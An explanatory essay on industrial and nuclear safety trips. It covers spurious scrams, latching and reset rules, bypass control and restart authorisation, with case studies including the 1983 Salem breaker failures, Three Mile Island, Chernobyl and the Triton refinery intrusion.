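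But a "real challenge" means only that a measured quantity reached its setpoint, or that an event such as a turbine trip required a scram in advance. The fuel might not have been damaged without the scram. The number of trips that prevented an accident must be well below 335, and nobody can determine it from trip reports.

Newer data have a similar limit. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists 41 initiating events for 2022, of which 34 were "general transients" that had no direct effect on the systems that remove decay heat. This category includes spurious scrams, but also turbine trips and partial losses of feedwater, for which a scram may well have been the right response.

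Perfect sensors and logic might have prevented many of the 100 spurious trips in 1983. Preventing the 335 real challenges would have required reducing plant disturbances that upset the reactor or changing the setpoints.

### Why a needless trip is also a safety cost

A trip changes temperatures, pressures and flows abruptly, and other equipment has to respond. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on components and hazards during restoration among the possible results. Frequent false trips can also make operators stop trusting the system. Sometimes the trip itself is dangerous, as when a valve on the outlet of a separator closes while oil and gas are still flowing in.

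For the furnace, this can change the choice of voting logic. The 2oo3 transmitters have a PFDavg about 0.0002 higher than the 1oo2 pair. Demands get past the relief valve once in 100 years, so 2oo3 adds about 2 explosions per million years. But it also avoids one spurious trip every 30 years, and someone has to relight the furnace after each spurious trip. If more than about one relighting in 16,000 ends in an explosion, 2oo3 is the better choice on safety grounds alone.

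After a scram, the turbine must stop taking steam, and pumps must keep supplying water to remove the decay heat. The NRC explains that if the turbine fails to trip, the steam it draws can overcool the reactor, which could damage the vessel or restart the chain reaction. Restarting the plant is also difficult. In 1983, 16% of all trips happened below 5% power, which Eisenhut attributed to the difficulty of controlling a plant during start-up and perhaps to more testing at low power.

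The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program estimates how close actual events came to core damage. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the chance of core damage at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 250,000, for a trip at South Texas 1 in which the plant also lost its outside power supply. An ordinary trip, with outside power and feedwater available, should carry much less risk.

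Even if each trip had a 4 × 10⁻⁶ chance of causing core damage, 41 trips a year would cause it somewhere in the fleet only about once in 6,000 years. With as many trips as in 1983, it would happen once in 500 years, which is uncomfortably often. The per-trip chance is close to the 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ that Eide and colleagues estimated for a Westinghouse scram failing when operators can help. When a scram is already this reliable, a plant that accepts many more needless trips to make it slightly more reliable could easily increase its total risk.

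For emergency equipment, the NRC has explicitly accepted more failures to trip. A diesel generator has trips that protect the machine itself, but as many as nine of them are bypassed when an accident signal starts it. Only a few, such as the one for low oil pressure, remain active. Stopping a healthy generator when the core needs cooling may be worse than losing one to overheating. NRC's *Equipment Protective Devices on Engineered Safety Features* rejected keeping all such trips active on generators, pumps and valves. In its model, the chance of core damage once the emergency systems start was 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. This rose to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ if the extra trips doubled the rate at which running equipment stopped, and to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ if they made it five times as high. These figures apply to accidents and other events that start the emergency systems, so they are much higher than the risk of an ordinary scram.

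### The argument over scram reduction

Reducing scrams is easiest to justify when it comes from removing their causes. If feedwater pumps fail less often, the reactor needs fewer scrams, so the protection system has fewer chances to fail when needed. At Eide and colleagues' rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per automatic scram, there would be one failure about every 90 years with 499 trips a year, and one about every 1,100 years with 41 trips a year.

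Other ways of avoiding scrams reduce the safety margin. *Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant* describes a 1980s industry effort to relax or remove scram setpoints without violating safety limits. Relaxing a setpoint is reasonable if it was stricter than necessary, but this relies on the safety analysis being right. An alternative in Idaho National Laboratory's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* is to lower the reactor's power automatically when a feedwater pump trips, so that the remaining pumps can supply enough water. The scram setpoints then do not need to change.

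A programme to reduce scrams may lead people to avoid scrams that the reactor needs. INPO wrote to the NRC about this several times between 1985 and 1989, even though it was helping to run the reduction programme. Its president, Zack Pate, argued that utilities could safely set their own goals as part of a broad set of measures, but that pressure from the regulator might reach the control room. An operator might then hesitate to scram the reactor, or a technician might calibrate an instrument less cautiously. He compared such pressure to the aviation regulator pressing a pilot to take off.

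INPO had reviewed 61 of the NRC's plant appraisals and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams. It also cited several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to scram, but admitted that it could not attribute the delays to the NRC. Its best evidence concerned another measure, the backlog of maintenance orders. The NRC's regional office had pressed one station to reduce its backlog, and staff there became reluctant to report defects. INPO's inspectors then found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they saw were missing from the system.

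According to Taylor, the NRC's staff disagreed that misuse of the indicators was widespread, though they promised clearer guidance. In 2002, the NRC was still using unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of critical operation as an indicator, and had just spent six months testing changes to it (NRC 2002).

The later record shows little sign that protection got worse. The NRC found a clear decline over the decade to 2023 in accident precursors that began with an initiating event, a category that includes reactor trips, and no trend in those that came from degraded equipment. Safety system starts fell from 0.29 to 0.14 per reactor between 1999 and 2008, roughly in step with scrams. These trends are consistent with the case for reducing scrams, but general improvements in maintenance could also have produced them.

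Operators also still scram reactors manually. Manual scrams were 13% of the total in 1983 and have been 40% since 2011. This is somewhat reassuring, but part of the increase has a less flattering explanation. INPO's indicator counted only automatic scrams, so an operator who saw a trip coming could keep it out of the statistics by scramming first, though this incentive at least favours shutting down early.

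Fewer scrams also mean fewer full tests of the protection system. In 1983, the average plant scrammed about every eight weeks, and each scram showed whether the rods would go in. At the recent rate, more than two years pass between unplanned scrams, so operators have to find hidden faults through deliberate tests.

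## Limits on blocking, interrupting and resetting a trip

Staff who want to keep a plant running can do more than put off a manual scram. They can disable an automatic trip in advance or cut it short once it has started, and they also control when to release it and start the plant again. People often confuse these four actions, but different rules apply to each. In the gas furnace used as an example so far, they would look like this:

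- Blocking a trip, or bypassing it, means disabling it in advance. A technician might do this before calibrating the pressure transmitter, so that the test does not shut off the gas.
- Interrupting a trip means stopping it partway. If an operator restored power to the solenoid valve while the fuel valve was still closing, the fuel valve would open again.
- Resetting a trip means releasing it after it has finished, so that the logic solver lets the fuel valve open.
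- Restarting means purging the furnace, opening the valve and lighting the burners.

### Why a trip has to finish

A trip often removes the signal that caused it. When rods enter a reactor whose power is too high, the power may drop below the setpoint within a second or two, even though the fault is still there. If the protection system stopped acting as soon as the signal cleared, motor-driven rods could stop partway into the core, and the power could rise again.

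In American reactors, once a safety system has started, automatically or by hand, the intended sequence of protective actions has to continue until it is complete. After that, "Deliberate operator action shall be required to return the safety systems to normal." The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) put this rule in clause 4.16 of IEEE 279, its 1971 standard for protection systems, and later in clause 5.2 of IEEE 603. *NRC Staff response to Question re* (Lauron, 2023), an NRC email to a reactor designer, includes the 1991 wording of IEEE 603 quoted here.

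IEEE had withdrawn the older standard, so Travers (1999) explains in *Amendment to SECY-98-294* which standard each plant must follow. New plants must meet IEEE 603. Plants that predate the 1999 rule but have construction permits from 1971 or later may use either standard, and older plants may keep to the terms of their own licences. The NRC (2025) has since proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603.

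A manual scram should also run to completion, according to a guide from the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor (AEC, 1973). NRC reviewers check a design's logic diagrams for "seal-in" features, another name for latches. NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) allows the latch to wait until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, provided the system still responds in time. A momentary electrical glitch therefore need not commit the plant to the whole sequence.

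Only the overall action has to latch. In the Westinghouse low-pressure trip, all four bistables can return to normal if the pressure recovers, but the trip breakers stay open until someone closes them, so the rods stay in the core. In General Electric's design, operators must wait about 10 seconds to reset a scram, which normally gives the rods ample time to go in.

The rule is harder to apply to emergency cooling, which may have to run for hours. Once a pump has filled the reactor vessel, it makes little sense to keep pumping. This problem came up when IEEE members voted on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, reports that changes to the text separated control of a protective action, which can include ending it automatically, from the return to normal. Under this reading, an emergency pump may stop when the water is high enough and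 restart if the level drops, but the system stays in emergency mode until an operator deliberately ends it.

The NRC has interpreted the second part of the rule strictly. Holtec, the company that Lauron was answering, wanted one latch in its SMR-160 reactor to release automatically. The latch held shut the charging line, a pipe that supplies water to the reactor's cooling system. In some very unlikely accidents, reopening the line without waiting for an operator would let the plant cool the core by feeding in water and bleeding off the heated coolant. The staff replied that clause 5.2 requires deliberate operator action to release the latch, so Holtec would have to justify an exemption. Holtec had cited Westinghouse's AP1000 as a precedent, but the staff said their review had found the AP1000 fully compliant.

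Holtec's argument was reasonable, since a latch that blocks a source of cooling water could make some accidents worse. But a circuit that can release a latch can also release it at the wrong time, so it seems right to make the designer justify each exception.

Clause 5.2 also allows "deliberate operator interventions" and devices that protect the equipment itself, such as the few trips that remain active on an emergency diesel generator. An operator can therefore interrupt a protective action, but apart from these devices, the system must not stop one automatically.

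### Partial power reduction in the RBMK

The Soviet nuclear safety rules of 1974 also said that a protective action should normally run to completion. If designers wanted an action to stop when its signal disappeared, they had to analyse whether that was acceptable. In 1991, a commission reporting to the Soviet nuclear regulator compared these rules with the design of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency reprinted the commission's report in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

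According to the design documents that the commission quotes, the system would drop all the rods and shut the reactor down completely only if the plant lost all electrical power. In every other accident, it would lower the reactor's power in a controlled way to a preset level and hold it there. The designers said the traditional fast, complete shutdown was unacceptable because RBMK plants supplied a large share of the power on their grids.

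This argument has some merit. An RBMK-1000 produced about 1,000 MW of electricity, so a scram would remove a tenth of the supply from a hypothetical 10,000 MW grid within seconds. If the grid then collapsed, hospitals and the cooling pumps of other reactors would lose power.

A partial power reduction is safe only if the lower power level is safe for the fault that has occurred, and the protection system usually cannot identify the fault. Idaho National Laboratory's proposed automatic power reduction for feedwater pump trips avoids this problem because it responds to one known fault and leaves the scram setpoints in place. The RBMK documents specified a power reduction instead of a scram for nearly all accidents.

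The commission concluded that the designers had judged the protection system by how well it served the electricity supply, although its proper function was nuclear safety. It found no other analysis of whether a protective action could safely stop when its signal disappeared. It ruled that the design violated the 1974 rules.

### Latches in process plants

IEC 61511 has a similar rule for process plants in clause 11.2.7, which Ed Marszal reads out in the Kenexis episode on resets. Once the SIS has put the process in a safe state, the process has to stay there until someone or something initiates a reset, unless the safety requirements specification directs otherwise. If the specification does not mention resets, Marszal advises installing a manual one.

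He illustrates the need for a latch with a fired heater that trips on high fuel gas pressure, measured downstream of the shutoff valves. When the valves close, the measured pressure falls and the trip signal clears. Without a latch, the valves would reopen, the pressure would rise, and the valves would close again, repeatedly. If the first surge of gas had blown out the flames, each cycle would add unburned gas to a hot furnace. Setting a much lower pressure for reopening would only slow the cycle, because the pressure drops to almost nothing whenever the valves are shut.

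A latch can be a single line of logic:

permit = healthy AND (previous permit OR reset)

"Healthy" means that the pressure is below the setpoint. The fuel valves can open only while "permit" is true. When the pressure gets too high, "permit" becomes false and stays false after the pressure recovers, until someone presses the reset button. Pressing the button while the pressure is high does nothing. If the button jams in the pressed position, "reset" is always true and the valves will cycle as if there were no latch, so designers often make the logic respond only to the moment when someone presses the button.

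Resetting and restarting can be separate steps or a single one. Most often, according to Marszal, an operator resets each valve separately on a control-room screen, and the valve then moves to its normal position. He advises against a single button that opens ten valves at once, since a plant has to start up in a certain order. After a runaway reaction, for example, operators would first close the depressuring valve, then start the flow, then fire the heater. For a pump in a refinery, the control-room operator resets the logic, and then someone walks out to the pump and presses "run". *5.2.2 Manual reset function* quotes a machinery standard that does not allow a reset to start any motion by itself, which is sensible because someone may have their hands in the machine.

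### Resets and bypasses without a person

Marszal proposes an automatic reset for the electrolyser's vent, but he thinks such resets are rare. He puts them at perhaps one safety function in a thousand, with a range from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

A more common difficulty is a trip that prevents the plant from ever restarting. Suppose a pump trips when the flow through it is too low. A stopped pump has no flow, so the trip signal never clears and the pump can never start. An operator could bypass the trip by hand and restore it once the flow is normal, but might forget the second step. Kenexis recommends automating both:

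1. When the flow drops, the SIS switches the pump off for 10 seconds to a minute and then bypasses the low-flow trip. The pump stays off.
2. An operator at the pump presses the start button, which also starts a timer.
3. If the flow does not reach a normal rate before the time runs out, the SIS stops the pump again.
4. If the flow stays normal for 5 to 10 seconds, the SIS re-arms the trip.

A person still has to start the pump in this sequence, so only the bypass handling is automatic. The main risk is that the pump runs without flow until the timer stops it, so the time limit has to be shorter than the time the equipment can run that way without damage.

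Reactors have a similar rule for operating bypasses, which disable a trip while the plant is in a condition that does not need it. Operators in Westinghouse plants block the low-power neutron trips during start-up because the reactor could not otherwise reach full power. When power falls again, the protection system must remove the bypass automatically, and under NRC guidance the operator "shall have no role in such removal".

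### Controlling a bypass

Maintenance bypasses are harder to automate, because only the technician knows when the work is finished. They also use up the allowance for failure quite fast. The furnace trip has a PFDavg of 0.0015 and a target of 0.002, which leaves 0.0005. If a bypass disables the whole trip and nothing replaces it, the furnace can spend only

0.0005 × 8,760 hours = 4.4 hours a year

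in bypass. A person who watches a separate gauge at the fuel valve, and who would close the valve in time nine times out of ten, extends this to about 44 hours. Even that may be too generous, because the calculation assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. People often bypass trips during start-ups and repairs, when disturbances are more common.

As quoted by Schneider Electric, IEC 61511 requires compensating measures for a bypassed device, just as for a failed one, and a hazard analysis must show that they reduce the risk enough. Operators must also know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. The standard does not set a fixed number of hours for a bypass. Kenexis likewise calls for a time limit and compensating measures. Instrumentation Tools gives a limit of 14 days for protective functions in the ordinary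 control system, but that would be far too long for the furnace trip. Fourteen days a year without the trip would add 0.038 to its PFDavg, which is 19 times the target.

Many plants use a signed permit that states which trip is bypassed, why, what protection replaces it and when the bypass must end. Instrumentation Tools also calls for a key lock or password on each bypass switch, and for an alarm or written procedure so that operators know the trip is off.

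Some plants let operators request a bypass from an ordinary control screen, where a computer fault could cause a false request. Kenexis describes one remedy, a separate "bypass enable" switch. The SIS ignores requests unless the switch is on, so leaving it on for convenience removes the protection. Alternatively, engineers can program the control system and the SIS to check each request by exchanging messages.

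At Chernobyl Unit 4, operators could disable safety systems and bypass automatic scrams by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the operating procedures allowed this in some circumstances. Jumper wires are a poor way to bypass a trip because they need no key, set off no alarm, and may be unknown to the next shift. The trips that operators disabled before the 1986 test probably did not determine the outcome, but the IAEA advisory group that reviewed the accident still thought the procedures and the operators had both treated disabling protection "rather lightly". The group was told that, after the accident, RBMK plants introduced an operating limit against bypassing the emergency protection system at power and a two-key system for the bypass itself.

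In the United States, the NRC's *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015) rejects test procedures that require jumpers or disconnected wires while a reactor is at power. It accepts administrative control over access to bypasses if only qualified staff can reach them and the control-room operator gives permission.

Rules and indicator lights don't always prevent safety equipment from being left out of service. In the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, two closed valves kept emergency feedwater from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes. Staff had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had a light for each valve, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody noticed the other.

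### Frozen latches in Ohio

Some plants put the latch on the solenoid valve itself, which stays in its tripped position until someone lifts a handle on it. This needs no programming, and it forces an operator to go and look at the equipment before resetting it. But it also sends people close to equipment that has just tripped, and companies have tried to keep staff further away since the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

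The handle also lets people defeat the trip. In the Kenexis episode, Marszal describes how workers have bent a coat hanger around a pipe above the valve to hold the handle up, so that the solenoid valve can never drop out.

Marszal describes a chemical plant in Ohio, without naming it or giving a date, where freezing rain did the same thing to every such valve at once by coating the handles and locking them in the running position. The storm also brought down the power lines. The pumps stopped, but the fired heaters kept burning, which can overheat the tubes once nothing is flowing through them. The SIS had backup power and sent all the shutdown signals, but the shutoff valves stayed open. Operators eventually made the plant safe using the ordinary control system's valves, and the company then started a project to remove the latches.

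This is only an anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible, and an ordinary PFDavg calculation would leave it out because it treats the demand and the failure as independent. If a storm that causes both comes once in 30 years, then once in 30 years the heaters' trip will be unavailable when it is needed, however reliable the valves are in good weather.

### When operators override a trip

The Ohio operators had to step in because the trip had failed, and they added protection. At Browns Ferry 3, the operators reset an incomplete scram, which briefly removed the pressure driving the rods in but let the discharge pipes drain. In both cases, the operators stepped in after the automatic action had gone as far as it could.

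Interrupting a trip in progress is much harder to justify, even though many trips are spurious. Suppose operators could stop a scram midway and could tell real trips from spurious ones 95% of the time. If they had done this in 1983, when there were about 335 real and 100 spurious automatic trips, they would have interrupted 95 spurious scrams but also 17 real ones. Interrupting the spurious scrams would have gained little, because a reactor loses most of its power in the first seconds of a scram and would still have to go through much of a restart.

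Emergency cooling is a harder case because operators have time to intervene and sometimes have good reason to. Too much cold water can overfill a system or stress a hot vessel. At Three Mile Island, the stuck relief valve caused the pressure to fall, which automatically started two large pumps about two minutes into the accident. The pumps injected about 3,800 litres of water a minute. Less than three minutes later, operators shut off one pump and throttled the other to below 400 litres a minute.

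They did this because the water level in the pressurizer was high and rising. They had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since without its cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure. But the rest of the system was losing water. Water boils at about 345 °C at the normal pressure of 155 bar, and at about 303 °C at 90 bar. As the pressure fell, steam formed in the pipes and the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer. The core later boiled partly dry, and about half of it melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a fairly minor incident if the emergency cooling had stayed on in the early stages.

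A stricter completion rule might have prevented this, but it would also have stopped operators from turning off a pump that really was overfilling the system. The operators' mistake was to rely on one indirect measurement while the low pressure that had started the pumps was still present. After the accident, the NRC told plants of this type to generally keep the injection pumps running until the water in the reactor's pipes was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. Operators could calculate this margin from the temperature and pressure, and at Three Mile Island it would have shown that the pumps should stay on.

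## Who authorizes a restart and what must be known first

When a trip has finished and its latch is holding the plant shut down, someone has to decide whether to start up again. Engineers let machines stop a plant without anyone's consent, but they normally leave the restart to people. The argument for this difference has five premises:

1. Delay in stopping is dangerous.
2. Stopping needs little knowledge of what went wrong.
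3. The cost of a needless stop is bounded.
4. Restarting brings the hazard back.
5. Restarting can wait for a diagnosis.

A rough calculation shows how these fit together. Take the earlier estimate that a needless scram costs about $10 million, and suppose that an accident would cost $10 billion (an invented figure). If *p* is the chance that an accident will follow unless the reactor stops, stopping is worthwhile when

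p × $10 billion > (1 − p) × $10 million

This holds for any *p* above about 1 in 1,000. A protection system should therefore act while an accident is still very unlikely and long before anyone could confirm the cause.

After the scram, each day of waiting costs a 1,000 MW reactor about $1 million in lost output. A day's investigation is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 1 in 10,000. The same investigation would have been a bad idea before the scram, because the reactor would have stayed in danger during the investigation.

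### Objections to each premise

Speed matters much less for slow hazards, such as a tank that takes four hours to overfill, so a plant with very reliable operators could reasonably let them decide.

Stopping requires little knowledge in the moment because designers have already worked out what is safe. The furnace trip can close the fuel valve at 1.5 bar, whatever made the pressure rise, only because somebody established that a closed valve is safe in all those cases. Stopping is not always safe, though. The US regulation on operating limits, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, requires a reactor that exceeds a safety limit to shut down, but for fuel reprocessing plants it makes an exception where a shutdown would further reduce the margin of safety.

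The $10 million estimate covers only the owner's lost output, not the effect on customers who lose power or the small risk that every trip adds. The cost is also limited only if the plant restarts within a reasonable time. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut down its three Browns Ferry reactors in 1985 because of safety and management problems, and Unit 1 did not run again until 2007. Although no trip caused that shutdown, it shows how long a plant can stay offline once its owner has to prove that it is safe.

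A restart brings back the heat, the pressure and the fuel. If the trip was spurious, this only returns the plant to the ordinary risk that its owner and regulator had already accepted. However, operators often need a diagnosis to know that a trip was spurious, so they cannot always assume this immediately after a trip.

The weakest premise is probably that a restart can wait. A submarine crew may need their reactor back within minutes, as on USS Thresher in 1963. In power stations, the pressure is mostly financial. Xenon-135 builds up in a core for several hours after a scram, because iodine-135, another fission product, keeps decaying into it. A Canadian CANDU reactor that trips from full power has roughly half an hour to restart before there is too much xenon for the chain reaction to resume. After that, operators must wait about a day and a half. At $40 per MWh, a 700 MW reactor that does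 not restart in time loses about $1 million in revenue, so operators have a strong reason to explain the trip within half an hour.

The argument also depends on people using the waiting time to find out what happened. Staff at the Salem plant had three days to do this in 1983 but did not do it.

### From the control room to the regulator

Control room staff decide most resets themselves. A 1993 U.S. Department of Energy standard covers how operators at the department's nuclear facilities should reset protective devices, from fuses to whole protection channels. Under the standard, operators should understand and correct the cause of a trip before they reset anything. Managers may list devices that operators can reset without a formal investigation and limit the number of resets. If a device trips again for no apparent reason, nobody should reset it until someone has found and corrected the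 cause. A trip that shuts down the whole facility calls for a thorough investigation, even the first time it happens.

At commercial reactors, the company normally authorizes a restart. The main exception, in § 50.36, applies when a reactor exceeds a safety limit, which is a limit on a quantity such as pressure that protects the barriers around the radioactive material. The company must then shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. Operation "must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission."

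This should happen rarely, because the same regulation requires setpoints at which the automatic action corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit. If the automatic system fails, the company must take "appropriate action", which may include shutting down, notify the NRC, and review the failure. The regulation includes no requirement for permission to resume in that case.

Treating a failed trip more leniently than an exceeded limit seems odd, since the trip is there to keep the limit from being exceeded. One possible defence is that such failures range from one bad channel out of four to a complete failure to scram, and applying the stricter rule to all of them would make the NRC rule on many trivial cases. But the wording makes no exception for a complete failure to scram, which is not trivial.

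The NRC can still keep a particular plant shut down. *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes three plants whose owners shut them down in the 1990s. The owners of Millstone and Salem had violated NRC regulations, and the owner of Cooper had safety concerns. None of the three could restart without the NRC's approval.

The wording of § 50.36 may change. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations that would also apply to existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

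American process plants have no regulator with the NRC's power over restarts. A plant's managers decide on an ordinary restart, and nobody in government has to approve it. The federal rule on process safety does require written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown, and a safety review before the start-up of a new or significantly modified plant.

### Salem 1, February 1983

On 22 February 1983, a transfer between electrical supplies failed at Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey. Operators lost some equipment and indicators, and many alarms went off. They took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant before the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator pulled the trip handle off its switch by mistake, put it back and tripped the reactor.

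By coincidence, conditions had become bad enough to trigger an automatic trip at nearly the same moment. Both trip breakers received the signal, but neither opened. Since the reactor shut down anyway, everyone assumed the protection system had worked. A computer had printed the exact sequence of events, but nobody read it closely enough to notice the failure, and the company restarted the reactor.

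Three days later, during the restart, the water in a steam generator fell low enough to require a trip. Both breakers failed again. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) reports that the operators saw the alarms but neither understood nor trusted them. They again spent 20 to 30 seconds checking the plant's condition themselves, then tripped the reactor by hand because of what they found. It took them about half an hour to realize that the automatic trip had failed.

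An NRC team arrived the next day and started asking questions. The company re-examined the printout from 22 February only after that, and found the first failure.

The operators had some reason to mistrust the trip alarm. Later tests showed that a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could light a trip alarm without tripping the reactor, so a lit alarm did not prove that a trip was due. The operators interviewed also could not say whether a red light on another panel meant that the system had sent a trip signal or that the breakers had opened. The NRC judged their response on 22 February fully satisfactory and their response on 25 February reasonable given their training and procedures.

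Neither failure damaged the reactor, but both happened at fairly low power. In *Lightning Strikes Twice*, Lochbaum (2012) argues that the same failure at full power could have caused a very serious accident. In the most demanding case the NRC considered, a complete loss of feedwater without a scram, the pressure would stay within design limits if the turbine tripped within about 90 seconds. A crew that took 30 seconds would have met that limit, but one that spent two minutes interpreting the alarms would not.

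The NRC fined the owner $850,000, its largest fine up to then, for starting the plant with broken trip breakers. The longer shutdown must have cost far more. On 11 April, over six weeks after the second failure, the NRC was still working on conditions for the restart. At $1 million a day, a shutdown of that length would cost about $45 million in today's terms.

### Why the breakers stuck

When the protection system cuts the current to a breaker's undervoltage attachment, a latch releases and a spring-driven lever lifts the breaker's trip bar. At Salem, friction in the attachment kept the lever from lifting the bar. The manual trip worked because it also powered the shunt coil, which at that time did not respond to automatic signals.

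The NRC's consultant, the Franklin Research Center, measured the force needed to lift the trip bars. Westinghouse gave a normal range of 20 to 28 ounces and a maximum of 31 ounces (about 880 grams). Five of the six Salem breakers examined needed 28 to 30 ounces, but the sixth needed 38. A worn attachment might still have opened the other five but failed to open the sixth.

Two breakers at the neighbouring Unit 2 had already failed, one in a test in August 1982 and the other during an actual trip on 6 January 1983. Staff then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on all the Unit 1 breakers, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. But they classed the work as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department did not review it, and they did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them.

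Both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before the first double failure. A successful trip or test was therefore weak evidence that the next one would succeed. The company had also been testing the breakers every week, and the NRC thought such frequent operation had probably helped wear out the attachments. It asked for monthly tests instead.

The NRC, the plant's owner and Westinghouse never fully agreed on the cause. Westinghouse blamed maintenance and ruled out design and manufacture. Franklin found rough latch surfaces. Westinghouse had started smoothing such surfaces by hand in 1973, after it made the Salem parts. Lochbaum suggests that an unapproved lubricant applied in January may have made the breakers stick. In March, the NRC listed corrosion from improper lubrication as a possible contributor. Dircks (1983), *Salem Restart Evaluation*, leaves corrosion off its list and names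 wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance, as the predominant cause.

Part of the uncertainty was avoidable. Soon after the second failure, staff lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, and nobody could make them stick again. Someone later damaged the remaining one. The NRC then planned instructions for preserving evidence after an incident. Such instructions matter because the people most eager to restart a plant will usually want to repair it first, which can destroy the evidence.

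### What the NRC required before Salem could restart

According to Dircks, the NRC's staff concluded that the company had identified the cause "sufficiently" for a restart, without insisting on a single proven cause. The company instead installed new attachments of the improved design, each of which had worked 25 times at the manufacturer and another 10 times on the breakers.

This is sensible but limited evidence. A part that failed once in every 12 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of passing 35 tests in a row. Tests on new parts also could not show how the parts would behave after years of wear, so the NRC asked for a longer test of about 2,000 operations and a schedule for replacing parts.

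The company also had to change what operators did when an automatic trip failed. The new procedure required them to trip the reactor by hand, without first assessing the plant, as soon as two panels showed a trip signal. One panel alone could show a signal that had already cleared, so the second confirmed that a trip was still needed. Training was harder to fix. In a random sample of five test papers, only one correctly listed the seven steps for shutting down a reactor after a failed trip.

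Management problems took longer still to resolve. Dircks's covering memo in *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) reported considerable progress on equipment and training by late March, but less on management. One management problem was that the plant's master equipment list, which staff used to check whether an item was related to safety, omitted the trip breakers. The NRC recorded its staff's eventual conclusion that the company had resolved the underlying causes and that Salem could restart.

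The new rules on who could approve later restarts depended on how much the reviewers understood:

| Result of the review at Salem | Who may authorize the restart |
|---|---|
| The cause is clear and all equipment worked as designed | Operations manager |
| The cause is unclear, or some equipment may not have worked | General manager, after an investigation and a review by the plant's safety committee |
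| The reactor exceeded a safety limit | The NRC, under § 50.36 |

Two senior licensed staff had to review each trip, interview the people involved, and attach the computer printout and recorder charts. The NRC doubted that the reviewers could interpret the printouts well enough, so the company also agreed to have an instrument specialist read every printout before a restart. That check might well have caught the 22 February failure.

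### Generic Letter 83-28

In July 1983, the NRC extended these lessons to the rest of the industry in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, better known as Generic Letter 83-28. The letter went to all companies with operating reactors, construction permits or applications for operating licences. It covered reviews after trips, the classification of safety equipment, testing after maintenance, and the reliability of the trip system, including automatic use of the shunt coil.

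Before a restart, a post-trip review should ensure that people fully understand why the reactor shut down and how the safety equipment responded. Reviewing the cause alone is not enough, because on 22 February Salem's staff investigated the trip but overlooked the failed breakers. According to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*, companies also needed equipment that could record and display enough data to answer both questions.

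Formally, the NRC's letter was a request for companies to report under oath, within 120 days, how far they complied and what they planned to change. A company could decline an item if it gave a safety reason. The letter also left decisions about ordinary restarts to the companies. With 499 unplanned trips in 1983, requiring NRC approval for every restart would have meant almost 10 decisions a week, probably leading to either long delays or cursory approvals.

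"Fully understood" is a demanding standard that even Salem's restart arguably did not meet. A company that applied it literally could keep a plant shut indefinitely over a fault that never recurs. The Salem procedure is better because, when the cause is unclear, it requires more investigation and a more senior decision but still allows a restart.

### Two trips at a Saudi refinery

At Salem, people knew why the reactor had needed to shut down but did not notice that the equipment had failed. In 2017, the safety system at a Saudi refinery shut down the plant, and the staff did not know why.

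In June 2017, a safety controller tripped part of a refinery. Its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined the logs and hardware and treated the trip as an equipment fault, and the refinery restarted. A second, larger trip followed in August. This time investigators looked further and found that intruders had reached the safety controllers and installed malicious software, now known as Triton. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the investigation, gave this account at a security conference in 2019. A US indictment made public in 2022 also attributes two emergency shutdowns to the intrusion.

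Neither trip physically damaged the refinery. Between the two trips, the plant ran for about two months with a safety system that outsiders could tamper with, so its trips might not have worked. Gutmanis thought a better investigation in June could have revealed the intrusion.

Some of this is hindsight, because nobody had publicly reported malicious software aimed at safety controllers before 2017, and a broken part was a far more likely explanation for a trip. Even so, "equipment fault" explains a trip only if someone can identify the faulty part and show how it caused the trip. Otherwise the cause is still unknown, and a more senior person should decide whether to restart.

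The DOE standard would have called for a thorough investigation after the first trip if that trip had shut down the whole facility. But Schneider Electric did investigate, so such a rule might not have changed the outcome. The investigators also needed to consider deliberate interference with the system, which engineers looking for worn or broken parts could easily overlook.

### Accidents during start-up

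A restart can be dangerous even when the cause of the trip was harmless. During start-up, temperatures and flows change quickly, operators do more by hand, and they often bypass some trips. The US Chemical Safety Board has repeated an industry estimate that process safety incidents are five times as common during start-up as in normal operation. The basis of that estimate is unclear, so the exact factor deserves little weight, but Eisenhut's figures for reactor trips at low power also suggest that problems are more common during start-up.

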